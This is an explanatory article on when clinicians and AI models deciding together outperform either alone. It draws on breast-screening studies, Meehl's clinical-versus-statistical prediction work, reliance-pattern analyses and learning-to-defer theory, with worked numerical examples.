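# Clinicians and AI models deciding together: when the combination beats either alone

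## What does it mean for a clinician and a model to do better together?

In clinician–AI teaming, a clinician and an AI model both contribute to a medical decision, such as whether an X-ray shows a cancer or which treatment a patient should have. Either may have the last word. The model is a computer program that has learned from past cases to turn a patient's data (an image, blood results, a written history) into a score, a label or a recommendation. A hospital that owns such a program can let its clinicians decide alone, let the model decide alone, or have the two work as a team.

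Choosing the team calls for comparing it with both the clinician alone and the model alone. The claim that "AI helps doctors" covers only the first comparison. Doctors may do better with the model than without it but still do worse than the model alone, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, distinguishes augmentation, in which the team does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which it does better than both the human alone and the model alone.

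A combination can improve on people alone without beating the model, as experiments on different tasks illustrate. The experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate models. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and people who saw the model's prediction 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the model. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73% and the team 90%, so only this task showed synergy, with the team beating both.

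*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines synergy with two inequalities. Let X be the truth, H the human's judgment, A the model's judgment and F the final decision. Synergy requires both Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), which is augmentation, and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X). Augmentation is still the right measure where law or safety rules out a model that decides alone. But a hospital in that position should know how much accuracy it loses by following the rule, so it also needs to measure the model's accuracy on its own.

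### One mammogram, four arrangements

Suppose a 58-year-old woman attends routine breast screening. One of the four X-ray images in her mammogram shows a faint patch in the left breast. She must either come back for further tests (a recall) or wait until the next round of screening.

Under **assistance**, a radiologist looks at the images and the model's output, perhaps a box around a patch and a probability, and makes the final decision herself. The box may draw her attention to something she would have missed, or she may decide the patch is just an old scar. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes assistance as by far the most popular arrangement.

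Under **deferral**, the system decides some cases itself and hands the others to a clinician. A component called the rejector chooses who decides each case. If the model had confidently classified the woman's images as normal, she would have received a normal result without a radiologist opening them. Because the patch makes the model's answer uncertain, the rejector passes her images to a radiologist, whose verdict stands. An ideal rejector hands over a case exactly when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right. It doesn't hand over every case the model is likely to get wrong, because the clinician may be even more likely to get some of them wrong.

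A hospital can also **combine two opinions by a fixed rule**. The radiologist and the model each reach a verdict without seeing the other's, and a formula combines them. Two of the simplest rules that Campagner and colleagues analyse are "recall only if both flag the case" and "recall if either does". If the radiologist flags the patch and the model does not, the woman goes home under the "both" rule and is recalled under the "either" rule. The "both" rule causes fewer false alarms but misses more cancers, which can be worthwhile when the disease is rare. The "either" rule has the opposite effect.

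A finer rule combines the verdicts using Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the model puts a woman's probability of cancer at 4%, and past cases show that the radiologist flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. Of 1,000 women with the same score, 40 have cancer and she flags 36 of them; 960 do not, and she flags 48. Of the 84 women she flags, 36 have cancer, so a flag raises the probability to 43%. Of the 916 she does not flag, 4 have cancer, so the probability falls to under 0.5%. This calculation assumes that, among women with cancer and among women without it, the radiologist's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the same kind of faint patch causes both to err, the formula counts one piece of evidence twice.

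The last arrangement is **independent reading with arbitration**, which English breast screening already uses with two human readers. The National Health Service (NHS) guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires two readers for every mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates by reviewing the case and making the decision. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. The second reading may not be fully independent, because blind reading is optional and paperwork can reveal the first reader's opinion. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a version in which the model replaces the second reader. If the first reader recalls the woman and the model's output is "normal", two readers who can see both opinions review her images.

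According to the NHS guidance, an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot increase the number of cancers found, because a cancer that neither reader flagged never reaches arbitration. What a model can improve therefore depends on where it enters the process. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which human readers first reached their usual decision without the model. If they decided against a recall but the model flagged the case, two or three senior readers looked again, so the model could only add cases for review.

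### What the numbers measure

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a reader, model or team correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Both depend on a reference standard, which is whatever a study counts as the right answer. A biopsy can supply that answer for a woman whom the readers recall, but if she is sent home, researchers have to wait to see whether she is later diagnosed.

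Some of the women who go home will have an interval cancer, a cancer that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds after a screen judged normal. English rounds are three years apart. By the figures in *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, screening finds cancer in 8 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 of the other 992 later develop an interval cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed 115,973 women at five UK services for 39 months. The services had recalled 4% of the women, and about 7 in 1,000 had a cancer that came to light only at the next round. Rounded, and on the simplifying assumption that readers passed every woman whose cancer appeared later, the picture is this:

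| Per 1,000 women | Cancer found at this screen | Interval cancer | Cancer found at next screen | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| No recall | 0 | 3 | 7 | 950 |

Specificity is 950 out of 982, or 97%. The same readings give a sensitivity of 8 out of 8 if the reference standard includes only cancers found at this screen, 8 out of 11 (73%) if it also includes interval cancers, and 8 out of 18 (44%) if it adds both interval cancers and those found at the next round.

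The sensitivity of the Google model that Kelly and colleagues tested varied in the same way. It was 91.3% on screen-detected cancers alone and 54.1% with the full follow-up, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader with the full follow-up. Counting only screen-detected cancers is unfair to the model, because a cancer is included only if human readers recalled the woman, so the model gets no credit for finding cancers they missed. Using the full follow-up is harsh on both the model and the human readers, because it also counts interval cancers, 80% of which left no sign on the previous mammogram, according to the NHS.

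A model of this kind produces a score, and somebody has to choose the operating point, which is the score above which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. When Kelly and colleagues ran the model silently at two London services, with a threshold based on older data, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they adjusted the threshold, the model flagged 6.7% and 10%. This can mislead anyone looking for synergy, since a team can appear to beat the model merely because someone set the model's threshold badly.

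"Better" also needs a definition when there are two figures to improve. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, because a rule that cleared every woman in the table would be right 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues and Warren and colleagues instead asked whether sensitivity and specificity were "non-inferior", meaning no more than five percentage points worse than the human comparison. A five-point drop in specificity would mean recalling about 49 more healthy women per 1,000 screened, which is more than the total number recalled now. The observed differences were far smaller, and Warren and colleagues suggest that a tighter margin for specificity would have been feasible.

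When a model states probabilities, its calibration also matters, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the event occurs. Among all women given a 10% probability of cancer by a calibrated model, about one in ten has it. But a model that gave every woman the average rate would be calibrated and useless. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a way of grouping patients. The finer the groups within which the probabilities hold, the more a clinician can learn from the model about an individual patient.

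### Decisions that no biopsy can settle

A tumour board is a meeting of specialists from several disciplines that recommends treatment for a patient with cancer. For bowel cancer, *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) lists surgeons, medical oncologists (who treat with drugs), radiation oncologists, radiologists and pathologists. The board considers the tumour's stage and molecular features and the patient's fitness, then chooses among surgery, drug treatment, radiotherapy and surveillance, often combining several in sequence.

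A biopsy can establish whether a patch in the breast is cancer, but no comparable test can establish whether a frail man of 82 should have had an operation, because nobody observes how he would have fared on the treatment he didn't receive. Two competent boards may advise him differently. Nikitaras and colleagues attribute these differences to the members' experience, local resources and institutional habits, as well as to the difficulty of the case.

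Researchers often use concordance, the share of cases in which a model and a tumour board recommend the same thing. Agreement can be a poor guide to who is right. In one study that Nikitaras and colleagues review, researchers compared the language model ChatGPT-4 with a board on 100 patients. Where the two partly disagreed, both recommendations complied with the German treatment guideline in 70% of cases. If the board's decision is also taken as the right answer, the board scores 100% and no team can beat it. Measuring synergy in treatment decisions therefore requires an independent standard, such as a guideline, the judgement of other experts or patient outcomes, against which the board's own decisions can also be tested.

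### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing expert judgment with formulas before AI existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl examined which predicts better when both use the same information and there are few possible outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each of 21 facts about Illinois prisoners as 0 or 1 and used the sum to predict whether they would violate parole. Two prison psychiatrists made predictions too. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 85% of the time for one psychiatrist, 80% for the other and 86% for Burgess's sum. Predictions that a man would violate it were right 30%, 51% and 51% of the time, respectively. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while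 the sum gave a prediction for every man.

Meehl kept finding the same pattern. A later analysis by Grove and colleagues, which Recht summarises, covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were clearly better than clinicians in 46% of them, about as good in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%.

Recht argues that the result almost follows from the rules of the contest. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with identical data relapse. A formula that always predicts "no relapse" for these patients is right 70 times in 100. A clinician who predicts relapse for 30 of them will be right about 58 times, because nothing in the data shows which 30 to pick. When the score is an average and everyone has the same data, no one can beat a formula that uses the correct group rates. The formula can still lose if its rates are wrong or if a change in the population has made them out of date. Otherwise, the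 clinician can win only by using information that the formula lacks.

A person can correct a model's prediction when they know a relevant fact that the model leaves out. Meehl gave the standard example. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, which the table doesn't include. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the prediction to near zero and be right. Campagner and colleagues formally assume that the human has a positive chance of being right both when the model misses a disease and when it raises a false alarm.

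In breast screening, earlier mammograms may give readers an advantage over the model. The model that Warren and colleagues tested did not analyse them, but the readers who arbitrated had them for about half the cases. A patch that has looked the same for six years is much less alarming than a new one. Readers reported that the earlier images changed their decision in 60% of the cases that had them.

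A changed decision may be a worse one, and exceptions such as broken legs can give a team synergy only if the team recognises them. Meehl never denied that clinicians could spot exceptions, but he proposed checking by collecting the cases in which a clinician insists that the patient is different and counting how often the clinician's prediction comes true.

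## When can a team be more accurate than both of its members?

Suppose a clinician and a model judge the same 1,000 cases separately, each answering "disease" or "no disease", and a reference standard later settles who was right. The cases fall into four groups:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

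Alone, the model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the clinician gets 850. Someone who always picked the right answer when at least one of them had given it would get 960 right, missing only the 40 cases that both got wrong.

With only two possible answers, the clinician and the model agree in 830 cases and disagree in 170. Suppose the team accepts every answer they agree on. When they disagree, siding with the clinician gains the team a case over the model if it is one of the 60 that only she got right, and loses one if it is among the 110 that only the model got right. If the team sides with the model in 80% of those 110 cases, or 88, it loses the other 22, so it must side with the clinician in more than 22 of her 60 to beat the model. If it does so in 40, it gets 790 + 88 + 40 = 918 cases right, compared with the model's 900.

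It is much easier for the team to beat the clinician than to beat the model. Even if the same team rescued none of the 60, it would score 878, which is 28 more than the clinician alone but 22 fewer than the model.

Giving the clinician more say does not by itself help. A team that sided with her in half of all disputes, regardless of who was right, would score 790 + 55 + 30 = 875, and no fixed share would lift it above the model's 900. To beat the model, the team has to side with her more often when she is right than when the model is right. Its rate of siding with her must be more than 110/60, or about 1.8, times as high in cases only she got right as in cases only the model got right.

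The scores of 900 and 850 do not determine how many cases there are to rescue. That depends on how far the errors overlap:

| Both wrong | Only model right | Only clinician right | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 15 (independent errors) | 135 | 85 | 985 |
| 40 (the example above) | 110 | 60 | 960 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 900 |

In the last row, the clinician is also wrong on every case that the model gets wrong, so the team cannot be more accurate than the model if it keeps the answers on which the two agree.

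### Reliance patterns in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues extend this accounting to teams that sometimes overturn an agreed answer. They record whether the clinician's first judgment, the model's advice and the final decision were each right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight "reliance patterns":

| Pattern | Clinician, model, final decision | Campagner and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
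| 111 | right, right, right | beneficial reliance |
| 110 | right, right, wrong | detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | right, wrong, right | beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | right, wrong, wrong | detrimental over-reliance |
| 011 | wrong, right, right | beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | wrong, right, wrong | detrimental self-reliance |
| 001 | wrong, wrong, right | beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | wrong, wrong, wrong | detrimental reliance |

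Synergy requires the team to be more accurate than both the model and the clinician. Patterns 111 and 011, where the team and the model are both right, add equally to the accuracy of each, so they don't affect the comparison. The team therefore beats the model if cases where the team is right and the model is wrong (101 and 001) outnumber cases where the model is right and the team is wrong (010 and 110). Likewise, the team beats the clinician if cases where the team is right and the clinician is wrong (011 and 001) outnumber cases where the clinician is right and the team is wrong (100 and 110).

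If the team always keeps an answer that both members agree on, patterns 001 and 110 never occur and the conditions become simpler. The first condition, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction, is then that pattern 101 is more common than 010. This means that when the team sides with the clinician against the model, she is right more often than not. In the worked example, the 22 lost cases are pattern 010 and the rescued cases are pattern 101. The second condition, Algorithmic Correction, is that 011 is more common than 100. If the model is more accurate than the clinician, Human Correction alone is enough, since a team that beats the better member also beats the worse one.

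These conditions differ from what researchers often call appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. A team could meet this standard by following the model in 66 of the 110 cases where only the model is right, and the clinician in 40 of the 60 where only the clinician is right. It would then get 896 cases right, still fewer than the model's 900.

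Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice and then made a final decision. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI system, and the researchers simulated the AI in the other five. The last two columns below, based on the paper's counts, show the share of right first answers that clinicians kept when the advice was wrong and the share of wrong first answers that they corrected when the advice was right.

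| Study | AI | Clinician | Model | Team | Kept right answer | Took correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding potential | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
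| Spinal X-ray | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

All seven teams beat the clinicians alone, but only the last three also beat the model. In the other four teams, the model was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction did not hold. Campagner and colleagues infer a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the model suppresses the clinicians' corrections.

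The counts fit that explanation poorly. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85–91% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so they had hardly stopped correcting the model, but they rejected most of its correct advice. In the bleeding study, only the clinician was right at first in 485 decisions, and clinicians kept their answer in 410 of them. Only the model was right at first in 1,025 decisions, and clinicians rejected its advice in 649. Clinicians in the colitis study accepted correct advice at almost the same low rate as those in the inflammatory-lesion study, yet the colitis team showed synergy because its model made more errors that the clinicians had avoided. In the colitis study, only the clinician was right at first in 635 decisions; clinicians kept 494 of those right answers and rejected correct advice 345 times. In the inflammatory-lesion study, there were only 397 such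 decisions; clinicians kept 336 right answers and rejected correct advice 350 times.

A strong model can therefore prevent synergy even if clinicians remain just as vigilant, because each rejection of its advice is more likely to be a mistake. These studies differ in too many other ways to show whether a strong model also makes clinicians less vigilant. To test that, researchers would have to vary the model's accuracy while keeping the clinicians and cases the same. All four failures to achieve synergy involved simulated advice, whose errors may not resemble those of a real system. The largest gain, in the X-ray study, is based on only 12 images, and the paper counts 288 decisions, although seven readers judging each image once would have made 84.

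Some of the measured synergy also came from clinicians who changed an answer that matched the model's. In the colitis study, the team got 70 more of the 4,336 decisions right than the clinicians had at first, and a net 37 of those came from such changes. The clinicians might have made some of them on a second look without any advice.

### Rules for combining two opinions

Telling good disputes from bad ones is easier when the clinician and the model have different strengths. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into types. They assume that the team's error on each type depends only on the two members' errors on that type and lies between them. The team's error on each type is then a weighted average, w × the clinician's error + (1 − w) × the model's error, where w can vary by type.

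In their example, doctors and a model grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and half the patients belong to each of two types. The figures are average errors in grades:

| | Doctor | Model | Weight on doctor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats both members because it gives more weight to the model on type 1 and to the doctor on type 2. With a weight of one half on both types, its error would be 0.625, midway between theirs. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, using the same weight for every type can't make the team more accurate than both members. Varying the weights can't do so either if one member is at least as good as the other on every type.

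Their general condition separates what the team gains from good weighting from what it pays for listening to the less accurate member. Let h and a be the clinician's and the model's errors on a type of case, and H and A their averages over all cases, with the model better on average. Rearranged, the condition gives the team's improvement on the model:

Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × E(w)

The covariance is large when the clinician gets more weight on the types where she has the advantage. The second term is the gap in average accuracy multiplied by her average weight. In the example, the improvement is 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.05 grades. When Donahue and colleagues keep the weights the same but make the two members' strengths more similar, the covariance falls to 0.10 and the team does worse than the model.

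A team can be more accurate than both members even when they find the same cases hard. If the doctor's errors are 1.48 and 0.02 on the two types and the model's are 0.53 and 0.47, both do worse on type 1, but the same weights again give the team an error of 0.45. The team's advantage depends on how much the gap between the doctor's error and the model's varies across case types.

A team with synergy can still be less accurate than the doctor alone for some patients. For type 2 patients, the average error rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. Donahue and colleagues prove that, on their assumptions, a team with synergy always leaves at least one type of case no better off than under the clinician alone. If that type consists mainly of, say, one ethnic group, that group can be harmed even though average accuracy improves.

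A team rarely knows each member's error on each type of case, so it might go by confidence instead. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show why this is risky even when both members state calibrated probabilities. The following invented example, with 1,000 patients, illustrates the problem:

| Patients | Model's probability of disease | Clinician's probability of disease | Patients with disease |
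|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 90% | 90% | 720 |
| 80 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 80 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 120 | 40% | 40% | 80 |

Both members are calibrated. For example, the model gives 800 patients a 90% probability of disease, and 720 of them have it. Each member answers "disease" above 50% and is right about 840 patients. They disagree about 160 patients, to whom one member gives 90% and the other 40%, and all 160 are healthy. A team that follows the more confident member answers "disease" for all of them and is right about only 760 patients overall. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. A 90% from either member is reliable on average, but not for the patients to whom the other member gives 40%.

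Peng and colleagues prove that this danger is general. A fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer is at least as accurate as the worse member in every possible setting only if it always follows the same member. The one exception is that it may switch when another member is completely certain (95% confidence is not enough), because a calibrated member who states 0% or 100% is always right.

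The theorem shows only that a rule chosen without knowing how the members' answers relate to each other and to the truth can't guarantee that the team will be more accurate than both members. Averaging may still work well in a particular hospital. Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they describe synergy as generally impossible for such rules.

Peng and colleagues point to two ways around the problem. The first relies on independent errors. When several jurors are each more often right than wrong and err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. But a hospital cannot assume that a clinician and a model err independently, particularly if they look at the same scan. The second is to learn from past cases for which the team has both members' answers and the outcome. In the invented example, a team with that record would learn to answer "no disease"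 whenever the members disagree and "disease" when both say 40%. It would score 960, whereas always choosing the better of the two members' answers would score 920.

### How different the errors must be

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition models sort photographs distorted by noise into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, boat and oven. They then used a statistical model to estimate the correlation in confidence, which was about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models.

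These researchers used a different test from synergy as defined here. They combined answers by formula, without either party seeing the other's, and asked whether a pair made up of a person and a model beat both a pair of people and a pair of models. It often did. Even a model less accurate than a person could be a better partner than a second person, because its errors were less like the first person's. A screening service that already pays for two readers faces a similar choice, although results from photographs of bears and ovens cannot establish how much radiologists' and models' errors overlap on mammograms.

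The mixed pair won only when the person and the model were similarly accurate. With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues found, the gap in accuracy had to be fairly small. It could be larger if the correlation between person and model were zero, but there would still be a limit. Steyvers and colleagues also needed images with known answers to estimate each party's reliability and the correlation between them, so their formula had the joint information that Peng and colleagues' rules lack.

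On the noisiest images, the mixed pair was right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only the categories the two had chosen. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the formula also accounted for their confidence and the errors each tended to make on particular categories.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, meaning that each party is more likely to be right where the other is wrong. In the table of overlaps, this means fewer than 15 cases that both get wrong. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that a decision maker can then find strategies that are guaranteed to improve expected utility, even with limited knowledge of how good each source of information is.

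### Information the model lacks

One reason the clinician and the model make different errors is that they have different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two weak signals are strong together. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the model each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who do not, using independent evidence. Among 100,000 people, the model flags 70 of the 100 with the disease and 999 healthy people, so someone it flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of someone the clinician flags. But both flag 49 of the people with the disease and only about 10 healthy ones, so someone flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill. Two flags might therefore justify a risky treatment that one would not.

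A team can be more accurate when its members share evidence than when it only chooses between their answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model has only the first fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the clinician has only the second, from the patient's history. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities and must then guess, so each is right half the time. A system that has only the model's fact and chooses whose guess to accept is also right half the time. If the clinician instead enters the second fact, the model can always name the right diagnosis. The team may therefore be able to correctly diagnose the 40 cases that both members get wrong in the opening example, if they share evidence as well as answers.

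When the clinician has evidence that the model lacks, it is also harder to decide when to consult her. This is because the rejector, the part of the system that chooses which cases to send to her, may be unable to identify the cases where she is better, as Nalisnick and colleagues show.

Comparing a clinician's accuracy with the model's can't show whether she has evidence the model lacks. She may learn something useful from talking to a patient and still be less accurate because she interprets the laboratory results badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that can detect such evidence. The test pairs patients the model can't distinguish, then swaps the clinicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the clinicians know nothing relevant beyond the model's data, the swaps should make the decisions neither better nor worse on average.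 If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions, the clinicians must be using other information.

The researchers tested this on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics, including blood results, blood pressure and pulse. Admission was the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

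| | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

By these figures, the score with a threshold of 1 looks slightly better than the doctors, because it misses few extra patients and avoids more needless admissions. But the swap test showed that the doctors had useful information that the score did not include. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics. A swap could change the number of errors only if the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. That was true of 44 pairs. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

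The doctors might, for example, have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which increase the risk of severe bleeding and are not part of the score. No algorithm restricted to the same nine characteristics could reproduce what they knew. A model that also read the list of medications might, so the result does not apply to models with more inputs. The result also doesn't measure how much a team would gain, because doctors who know something useful in 42 pairs out of 1,000 must still use it in the right cases and otherwise follow the score.

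Admission may also have influenced the outcome. Patients in hospital can more easily get an urgent procedure, and that procedure counts in the study as proof that they needed admission. This would make the doctors look more accurate than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is reduced because specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually chose who had a procedure, and because they could see from the records which discharged patients came back. But they acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome.

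### When the model improves

Suppose the model in the opening example improves from 900 correct answers to 940 while the clinician stays at 850. The team's chance of being more accurate than both members then depends on which 40 errors the model stops making.

| | Only model right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 110 | 60 | 40 | 960 |
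| New model fixes errors the clinician shared | 150 | 60 | 0 | 1,000 |
| New model fixes errors the clinician could have caught | 110 | 20 | 40 | 960 |

A team that keeps 80% of the cases only the model gets right would lose 30 of them in the second row. To beat the model, it would need to rescue more than 30 of the 60 cases only the clinician gets right, which is harder than before but possible. In the third row it would lose 22 cases and could rescue at most 20, so even clinicians who caught all 20 would do worse than the model alone unless they also learned to follow it more often. A test-set accuracy of 94% does not distinguish these two models.

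In a more general theory of this process, Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a large pool of small clues. The clinician has some of these clues and the model has some, and overlap is the share of the model's clues that the clinician already has. More capable models use more clues. If they draw them at random from the same sources, the overlap stays roughly constant as they improve.

An ideal clinician, who knows how much her evidence overlaps with the model's, benefits from any model that adds something new. Even when the model is very strong, she improves the team's accuracy as long as she has clues that it lacks. Amin and colleagues contrast her with a clinician who counts shared evidence twice and so becomes too confident when the model agrees with her.

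For this second clinician, synergy depends on both overlap and the model's precision, which is the inverse of the variance of its errors. Even a weak model helps if less than half of its clues are familiar to her, but a weak model makes her decisions worse if more than half are. Suppose her own evidence is as precise as what everyone knows beforehand. With an overlap of 45%, the formulas give synergy until the model is about 1.5 times as precise as she is. With an overlap of 67%, synergy requires a model between 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as she is. With an overlap of 75% or more, there is no synergy at any level of precision, and the best choice switches directly from the clinician alone to the model alone as the model becomes more precise.

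Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, a model alone will eventually be more accurate than the team. This assumes that the model's sources contain enough evidence for it to pass the threshold. Hospitals should not rely on the exact figures, because the analysis assumes that clinicians never learn and covers normally distributed quantities rather than yes-or-no diagnoses. The theory suggests that synergy could last longer if clinicians give less weight to evidence the model also has, or if models concentrate on what clinicians miss.

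Giving a model new inputs can reduce what clinicians add to its predictions. A breast-screening model that learned to compare earlier mammograms would use some of the evidence that now gives human readers an advantage. The swap test can check for this because it works with a model's prediction in place of the patient's data. A hospital could pair patients who get the same score from its new model and see whether its clinicians can still tell them apart.

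A model trained to be right where clinicians are weak may do worse on cases that clinicians find easy, and people who see it fail there may ignore it when they need it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, formalise this conflict by assuming that people trust a model less the more often it contradicts them when they feel sure. They train two models, one that tends to agree with people where they are confident and one that specialises in cases where they are not, and switch between them. In tests that combined real data on people's accuracy and confidence with simulated reactions to advice, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a model trained only to be accurate.

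## How does a model learn when to hand a case to a clinician?

In a deferral system, the rejector chooses whether the model (often called the classifier) or the clinician handles a case. It has to choose before the clinician has looked at the case, so it needs a way to predict how well she would do.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rejector ignores the clinician. Suppose a model gives each skin lesion a probability of being melanoma. A hospital could accept "benign" when the probability is below 10% and "melanoma" when it is above 80%, and send the rest to a dermatologist. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that developers can set two such thresholds for an existing model without retraining it.

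Computer scientists have studied this approach, called rejection learning, since the 1950s. It usually assigns the same penalty to every handover. If that penalty is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

Madras and colleagues prove that rejection learning, in which a model learns to pass on cases it is unsure about, is equivalent to a method that takes the clinician into account if she is equally likely to err on every case. Otherwise, a model that uses a confidence threshold can hand over the wrong cases. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes them on, but the clinician is even worse at recognising them. The patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model can also keep a case because it is fairly confident, even though the clinician would almost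 certainly be right.

In a benchmark from *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), choosing which cases to hand over by the estimated difference between the model's and the expert's errors worked better than choosing by the model's confidence. When the system had to hand over 75% of cases, the estimated difference gave a score of 53.9, while confidence gave 48.3, slightly worse than choosing at random (49.2). When it had to hand over 25%, confidence beat random choice by 63.7 to 61.5, but the estimated difference scored 66.1.

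### The optimal rule

Learning to defer, the name that Madras and colleagues gave their approach, trains the system to reduce the errors of the model and the clinician together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a system loss. With a constant cost for each consultation, it is:

L = E[ 1(h(X) ≠ Y) × 1(r(X) = 0) + (1(M ≠ Y) + c) × 1(r(X) = 1) ]

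X is the patient's data, Y is the correct answer, h(X) is the classifier's answer and M is the clinician's. The rejector r(X) is 1 if the clinician decides and 0 if the classifier does. 1(…) is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over patients. The penalty for each consultation, c, is measured in errors. Setting c at 0.05 means the hospital would accept one extra error to avoid 20 consultations.

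The best rejector minimises the expected loss for each patient separately. If the model has probability p of being right and the clinician has probability q, the expected loss is 1 − p when the model answers and 1 − q + c when the clinician does. The system should therefore defer when q − p is greater than c.

The table applies the rule to three invented patients, with c set at 5 percentage points. For comparison, it also shows a threshold rule that defers whenever the model's chance of being right is below 80%.

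| Patient | Model right | Dermatologist right | Difference | Threshold sends to | Optimal rule sends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, dark irregular mole | 97% | 99% | +2 | model | model |
| Ben, pale lesion without pigment | 62% | 55% | −7 | dermatologist | model |
| Carol, lesion on an old scar | 85% | 95% | +10 | model | dermatologist |

Both rules send one patient to the dermatologist, but the threshold sends her the one she is most likely to get wrong. With 100 patients of each kind, the threshold would lead to 63 errors and the optimal rule to 46. If her time were unlimited, the optimal rule would send her Ann as well.

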